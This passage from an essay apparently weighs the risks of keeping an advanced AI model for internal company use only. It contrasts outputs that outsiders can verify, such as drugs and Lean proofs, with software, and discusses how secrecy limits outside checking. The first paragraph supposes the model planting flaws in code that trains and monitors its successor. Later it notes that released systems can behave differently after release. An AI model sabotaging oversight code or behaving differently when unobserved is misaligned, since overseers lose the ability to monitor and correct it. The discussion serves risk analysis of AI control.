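Restricting access to a company's own staff prevents some harms, because criminals cannot ask the model for help and a few thousand employees are easier to supervise than a billion users. But the staff still receive everything the model produces. If they use it to write the code that trains and monitors its successor, they are doing automated alignment research with fewer people watching, and they are deploying the model's work where a planted flaw could do the most damage.

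The plan is more promising for outputs that a company can release without also releasing the model's abilities. A drug molecule has to go through the same trials whoever designed it, and anyone with a large enough computer can check a proof written in Lean. Outsiders have to check and deploy these outputs, and the best evidence on how well this works is the record of AI-designed drugs and machine-checked proofs. A company that sold software or smaller AI models made by its internal system would be asking for much more trust, since these can behave differently after release.

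Secrecy also makes some claims harder to test. Outsiders could repeat every check on the Riemann proof because Alpöge published the files, but they could not settle the dispute over Google's chip layouts that way because Google had not released the designs it used for its comparison. A company with an internal model could let outsiders test each finished product without giving them any way to judge the methods behind it. They could not then reproduce the work, and would have to go back to the company for the next product.
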